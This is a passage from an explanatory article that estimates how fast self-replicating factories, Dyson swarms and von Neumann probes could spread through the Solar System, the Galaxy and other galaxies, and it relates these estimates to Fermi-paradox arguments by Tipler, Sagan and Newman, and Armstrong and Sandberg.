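These stages add up to between 55 and 63 doublings, although Shubov's summary gives about 50. The difference seems to come from the last stage, since growing from 10¹² to 10¹⁹ tonnes takes only 23 doublings. At one doubling a year, 50 doublings would take half a century, and the resulting system would use less than 1 percent of the Sun's output.

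A shortage of people would probably slow this growth more than a shortage of energy. Shubov expects the number of astronauts to slightly less than double each time the factory doubles. The early colony can bring them from Earth, but the later stages require a billion inhabitants and then 10¹⁶, and a population of tens of thousands cannot keep nearly doubling every year through births. Without automation, the time needed to raise and train people would eventually limit growth. Reliance on imports is also a problem, as it is for NASA's lunar factory, unless the colonies learn to make the complicated parts as they grow.

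### Keeping the collectors from colliding

Armstrong and Sandberg do not consider collisions a major difficulty, because collectors have plenty of power for small corrections to their orbits. *Ground to Dust* (2025) calculates that without such corrections, each collector in a dense swarm with random orbits would hit another in about one orbit, and the debris would then destroy the rest. At the Earth's distance from the Sun the swarm would last about a year, and at Mercury's, where an orbit takes 88 days, only a few months. Gravity between the collectors would also disturb the swarm, but only after about a thousand orbits.

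Collisions are rarer in a sparse swarm. *Dust to Dust* (2026) estimates that a sparse swarm built only to block some of a star's light could last about a million years without guidance at the Earth's distance. A swarm built on the 35-year schedule would cover less than 1 percent of the sky around the Sun when the last of Mercury's material was launched. It would then fill up within five years, so the guidance system would have to handle most of the traffic almost at once.

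Some arrangements need less control. *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (2026) finds that reflecting discs of the right size and weight can keep their positions without active steering, either hovering on sunlight or in orbit. Light pressure can also shift an orbit sideways, so that its plane no longer passes through the star. Builders could then stack many orbits in parallel so that they don't cross. This works much better for thin reflectors than for iron sheets half a millimetre thick, which are too heavy for sunlight to move much.

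*Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* nevertheless warns that large swarms may be impossible to maintain for long because of collisions and asteroid impacts. Smaller projects would face less of this risk. *Review and viability of a Dyson Swarm as a form of Dyson Sphere* describes 5.5 billion satellites around Mars, which could match the world's 2019 power consumption of 18 terawatts within 50 years of starting construction. That is about 3 kilowatts per satellite, and the total is less than a trillionth of what a complete swarm around the Sun would deliver at Armstrong and Sandberg's efficiency.

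## Replicating probes and the Galaxy

Once replicators have used up the planets of one star, they can keep multiplying only by travelling to other stars. The nearest star to the Sun is 4.2 light-years away, so travel time soon limits growth more than energy or materials do.

### Tipler's argument

The first estimates of how fast replicators could spread came from a dispute about whether aliens exist. Gizmodo's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox II* recounts Michael Hart's calculation that colonists moving at a tenth of the speed of light could cross the Galaxy in 650,000 years, or two million if they stopped to build new ships. Since no aliens are here, Hart concluded that the Galaxy contains none. The physicist Frank Tipler replaced the colonists with self-copying probes in a 1980 paper, translated into Catalan as *Els éssers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen* (1981).

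1. Chemical rockets launch three probes past Jupiter and close to the Sun, which gets them to 90 kilometres per second, or 0.0003 of the speed of light. They reach a nearby star after 10,000 years or more. If one probe in 10,000 fails, the chance of losing all three is one in a trillion.
2. The probes use asteroids and comets to build faster ones, which travel at 5 percent of the speed of light.
3. Stars are about five light-years apart, so each flight takes 100 years. Tipler allowed another 100 for building the next probes.
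4. The frontier therefore advances five light-years every 200 years and crosses the Galaxy in four million.

Using only 1980 rockets, the probes would take 300 million years to cross the Galaxy, a small part of its age of more than 11 billion years. Tipler estimated that the three launches would cost about $3 billion, a tenth of the cost of the Apollo programme. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) states much the same conclusion as Tipler, that if a single civilisation had sent such probes, they should have reached every star by now.

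In *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, a set of letters that *Physics Today* printed in 1982, the astronomer Frank Drake objected that interstellar probes would need too much energy. He calculated that sending a probe of hundreds of tonnes at a tenth of the speed of light would take 10²² joules, as much energy as the United States produced in a century. This is a strong objection for a civilisation with one planet's energy supply, but a complete Dyson swarm at Armstrong and Sandberg's efficiency would collect that much in less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

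### Sagan and Newman's reply

Carl Sagan and William Newman answered Tipler in 1983. According to Centauri Dreams, they argued that unchecked probes would by now have consumed a huge fraction of the Galaxy's raw materials. They said any civilisation able to build such probes would see the danger to itself and others and decide not to.

Tipler's own figures imply alarming growth if nothing limits the doubling. He put a probe's mass at about 1,000 tonnes. If the probes' total mass doubled every 200 years, it would match the mass of all the stars in the Galaxy, roughly 10⁴¹ kilograms, after 116 doublings, or about 23,000 years. Sagan and Newman assumed a much higher copying rate than Tipler.

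Tipler had already considered the loss of control in his 1980 paper. Designers could build the controlling program so deeply into the machine that a copy without it would not work. Colonies that the probes founded for their makers could destroy any probe that escaped control. Or the makers might accept losing control, because a machine with human-level intelligence would be a person and their heir. In a 1986 letter to The New York Review of Books, he argued that nobody could restrict the reproduction of people with metal skin any more than that of people with black skin.

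That last answer concerns the machines' rights and does not protect the Galaxy's planets. The technical safeguards would have to be extraordinarily reliable. The Galaxy has about 250 billion stars. If one probe went to each, and the safeguard failed in one copy per trillion, the chance of at least one runaway would still be 22 percent.

Engineers could also limit the number of copies. *The prospect of von Neumann probes* (2022) describes Ellery's proposal for a counter modelled on telomeres, the ends of chromosomes that shorten each time a cell divides. When the count ran out, the machine's memory would degrade. The counter can fail, as the telomere limit does in cancer cells, so the editorial calls for several layers of protection.

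The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford suggested a different form of restraint in his letter to *Physics Today*. A careful civilisation might keep its probes within a few hundred parsecs of home (a parsec is 3.26 light-years) because cosmic rays would alter their programs. Thousands of regions that size could fit in the Galaxy without much overlap.

Restraint explains an untouched Galaxy only if everyone practises it. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that one dissenting group within one civilisation could launch the probes. They also suggest that an early civilisation could send out probes to stop anyone else from building more. Restraint would then depend on a single decision, though those probes would themselves have to spread everywhere. Tipler's argument needs an equally sweeping assumption, stated in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007), that an intelligent species will inevitably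 expand and never stop. The lack of visible probes is not enough to show which view is right.

### The doubling time set by distance

The 23,000-year estimate is impossible, because light itself takes about 100,000 years to cross the Galaxy. Suppose replicators have filled a sphere of radius r, and their frontier moves outwards at speed v. The matter within reach is proportional to r³. To double it, they must extend the radius by a factor of the cube root of 2, or 1.26, which takes

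0.26 × r/v.

The next doubling takes 0.26r/v years, where r is the radius in light-years and v is the speed as a fraction of the speed of light. At a radius of 100 light-years and half the speed of light, it takes 0.26 × 100/0.5 = 52 years. Each further doubling takes 26 percent longer than the one before.

The Galaxy is a disc a few thousand light-years thick. Once the frontier reaches the top and bottom, the matter within reach grows as the square of the radius, and the factor rises from 0.26 to 0.41. The last two rows of the table use the larger factor and assume that the replicators started near the centre.

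| Radius reached (light-years) | Next doubling at half the speed of light | At a tenth | At the speed of Tipler's first probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 years | 26 years | 8,700 years |
| 100 | 52 years | 260 years | 87,000 years |
| 1,000 | 520 years | 2,600 years | 870,000 years |
| 10,000 | 8,300 years | 41,000 years | 14 million years |
| 35,000 (last doubling) | 29,000 years | 150,000 years | 48 million years |

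Estimates that count only doublings can therefore be far too high. Centauri Dreams reports a calculation by Gregory Matloff in which the number of occupied star systems doubles every 500,000 years and reaches 68.7 billion after 18 million. The slowest probes he considered take about 10,000 years to travel one light-year, so they could travel 1,800 light-years in that time. A sphere of that radius contains at most about 100 million stars. The stars' own drift would carry the probes somewhat further, but not nearly far enough to reach 68.7 billion systems.

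The speed limit weakens Sagan and Newman's scenario less than it might seem, because replicators that could not consume the Galaxy in 23,000 years could still reach all of it in a few hundred thousand to a few hundred million years. Planets and asteroids would be much easier to take apart than stars.

### When faster copying still matters

Replicators can grow exponentially out to a radius of 3v/λ, where v is their travel speed and λ is their growth rate. Beyond that radius, travel speed limits their growth, and faster copying helps only if it makes the frontier move faster. The radius is about two light-years for replicators that double every year and travel at half the speed of light, which is less than the distance to the nearest star. It is about 150 light-years for the probes in Freitas's *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (1980), which double every 347 years and travel at a tenth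 of the speed of light.

If each hop covers a distance d and each stop lasts a time t, the frontier advances at

d/(d/v + t).

The table applies this to probes that travel at a tenth of the speed of light.

| Length of each hop (light-years) | Length of each stop (years) | Time to travel 100,000 light-years (million years) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 11 |
| 5 | 100 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.02 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 1.05 |
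| 1,000 | 1 | 1.00 |

Copying time greatly affects how fast probes spread if they stop at every star, but hardly affects it if they make long hops. Ellery's estimate that probes could colonise the Galaxy in 24 generations and about a million years must rely on long hops, because 24 hops of five light-years cover only 120 light-years.

Long hops require more copies at each stop. Near the Sun, a sphere with a radius of 1,000 light-years contains about 17 million stars, so a factory that sent a probe to each would first need 24 doublings. This would take 24 years at one doubling per year, but 8,300 years at 347 years per doubling, which is almost as long as the longest flight.

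Slow conversion can also make distance less important. At the heat limit, replicators might need 1,400 years to dismantle a planet like Mercury. If their frontier moved at half the speed of light, a zone 700 light-years deep behind it would contain planets still being dismantled. Converting an Earth-sized planet at 300 kelvins takes about 80 million years, far longer than crossing the Galaxy, so heat would determine when the last planet disappeared.

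The frontier may not move in a straight line either. Drake (1985) discusses a model by Newman and Sagan in which colonies spread like a diffusing gas. A single line of descendants that chose every direction at random would need about 100 million hops of five light-years to get 50,000 light-years from home, compared with 10,000 hops in a straight line. A growing population spreads faster because some of its members always head outwards. Armstrong and Sandberg cite Newman and Sagan's work for an estimate of 50 million to one billion years to colonise the galactic disc.

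### Launching probes to other galaxies

In Armstrong and Sandberg's scheme, probes travel from the Solar System directly to every galaxy they can reach, instead of spreading through a chain of short hops. On arrival, each probe would build a swarm and launch more probes to the surrounding stars, so two or three generations would be enough. Copying errors would also have far less chance to build up than in a chain of 20,000 stops across one galaxy.

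A launcher in the Solar System can accelerate the probe, but the probe must carry the fuel to slow itself down. The rocket equation gives its mass at launch:

v = c·tanh[(w/c)·ln(m₀/m₁)],

where m₀ is the launch mass, m₁ the mass that arrives and w a measure of how fast the exhaust leaves. Armstrong and Sandberg assume a 30-gram replicator, about the mass of 30 small acorns. The launch times below assume that all the power from a complete Dyson swarm goes into the launches.

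| Rocket for slowing down | Launch mass | Speed (percent of light speed) | Galaxies within reach | Probes per galaxy | Time to power all launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 35 tonnes | 50 | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 15 tonnes | 80 | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 5 kilograms | 99 | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |

The masses depend strongly on the rocket's efficiency, because it appears in an exponent. The fission rocket gets 90 percent of the energy its uranium could theoretically release. At 50 percent, the 35-tonne probe would weigh about 3,400 tonnes, and the launches would take two days instead of half an hour.

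Armstrong and Sandberg also consider probes that each carry a 500-tonne replicator. Launching them with fission rockets would take 938 years, which they call insignificant on a cosmic scale. Fuel would be a bigger problem than energy, because the probes would need about 40,000 times as much uranium as they estimate Mercury contains. Mercury has enough uranium for probes with 30-gram replicators.

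Dust limits the fastest probes. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a probe can survive an impact of 800 kilojoules, about the energy of a grenade. At 99 percent of the speed of light, a grain of about a billionth of a gram hits that hard. The number of probes needed for one to arrive, on average, is

exp(dAρ),

where d is the distance, A the probe's cross-section and ρ the number of dangerous grains per unit volume. For a probe one square centimetre across and the most distant galaxies, this comes to about 31. Sending 40 does not guarantee an arrival, as they suggest, but gives about a 73 percent chance. If dangerous grains were ten times as common, each of those galaxies would need some 700 trillion probes. Armstrong and Sandberg name dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest parts of their design.

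Space within a galaxy is much dustier than the space between galaxies, though probes there can travel more slowly. Drake raised the possibility of unknown particles a centimetre across, which could destroy a spacecraft moving at a few percent of the speed of light. A one-gram particle would hit a probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light with the energy of about 100 tonnes of TNT. But Drake noted that studies of meteors have found no sign of such particles in the inner Solar System.

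### How much matter is within reach

The expansion of the universe eventually ends even cubic growth. Distant galaxies recede ever faster, and beyond a certain distance nothing launched today can catch them. Expansion also slows the probes relative to the galaxies they pass. A probe's momentum falls as 1/a, where a is the size of the universe relative to today. The total distance it covers, scaled to the universe's present size, is the integral of v/a over all future time, where v is its speed relative to the galaxies it passes.

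With Armstrong and Sandberg's figures for the expansion of the universe, a probe launched at 99 percent of the speed of light can reach galaxies that are now up to 13 billion light-years away. At 50 percent, it can reach those up to four billion light-years away. A light signal sent today could reach galaxies now about 15.5 billion light-years away.

Even the fastest probes could reach only about 2 percent of the bright galaxies in the observable universe, or 4.1 billion galaxies. Growing from one galaxy to that many takes 32 doublings, which *E. coli* completes in less than 11 hours. According to the video makers Rational Animations, the probes would keep arriving for about ten billion years.

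Waiting puts comparatively few galaxies out of reach. Each year of delay shortens the reach of a light signal by one light-year in 15.5 billion, which reduces the reachable volume by about one part in five billion, or roughly one bright galaxy. If builders took 1,400 years to finish a swarm instead of 35, they would lose fewer than 2,000 galaxies, while raising the probes' speed from 50 to 80 percent of the speed of light would gain more than 600 million.

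### Other expanding civilisations

Civilisations elsewhere could have used the same method. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached the Milky Way from 2.6 million galaxies. For probes launched five billion years ago at 99 percent of the speed of light, the number is 388 million. If expansion is as easy as they think, the absence of aliens is harder to explain than Tipler supposed.

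Such civilisations might also compete for territory. The economist Robin Hanson argues that colonists who spread in short hops would evolve to expand as fast as possible and leave nothing useful behind, because the fastest groups would always reach new stars first. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that two or three generations leave little time for that kind of evolution.

Fast expansion would also be hard to see coming. Rational Animations refers to a model of "grabby" aliens, in which anyone close enough for us to see would probably have arrived already and taken our place. The light from a civilisation that starts to expand at a distance D reaches us only

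D/v − D/c

before its probes do, ignoring the expansion of the universe. From a billion light-years away, that is a billion years' warning at half the speed of light, but only ten million at 99 percent. An empty sky is therefore better evidence against slow replicators than against fast ones.
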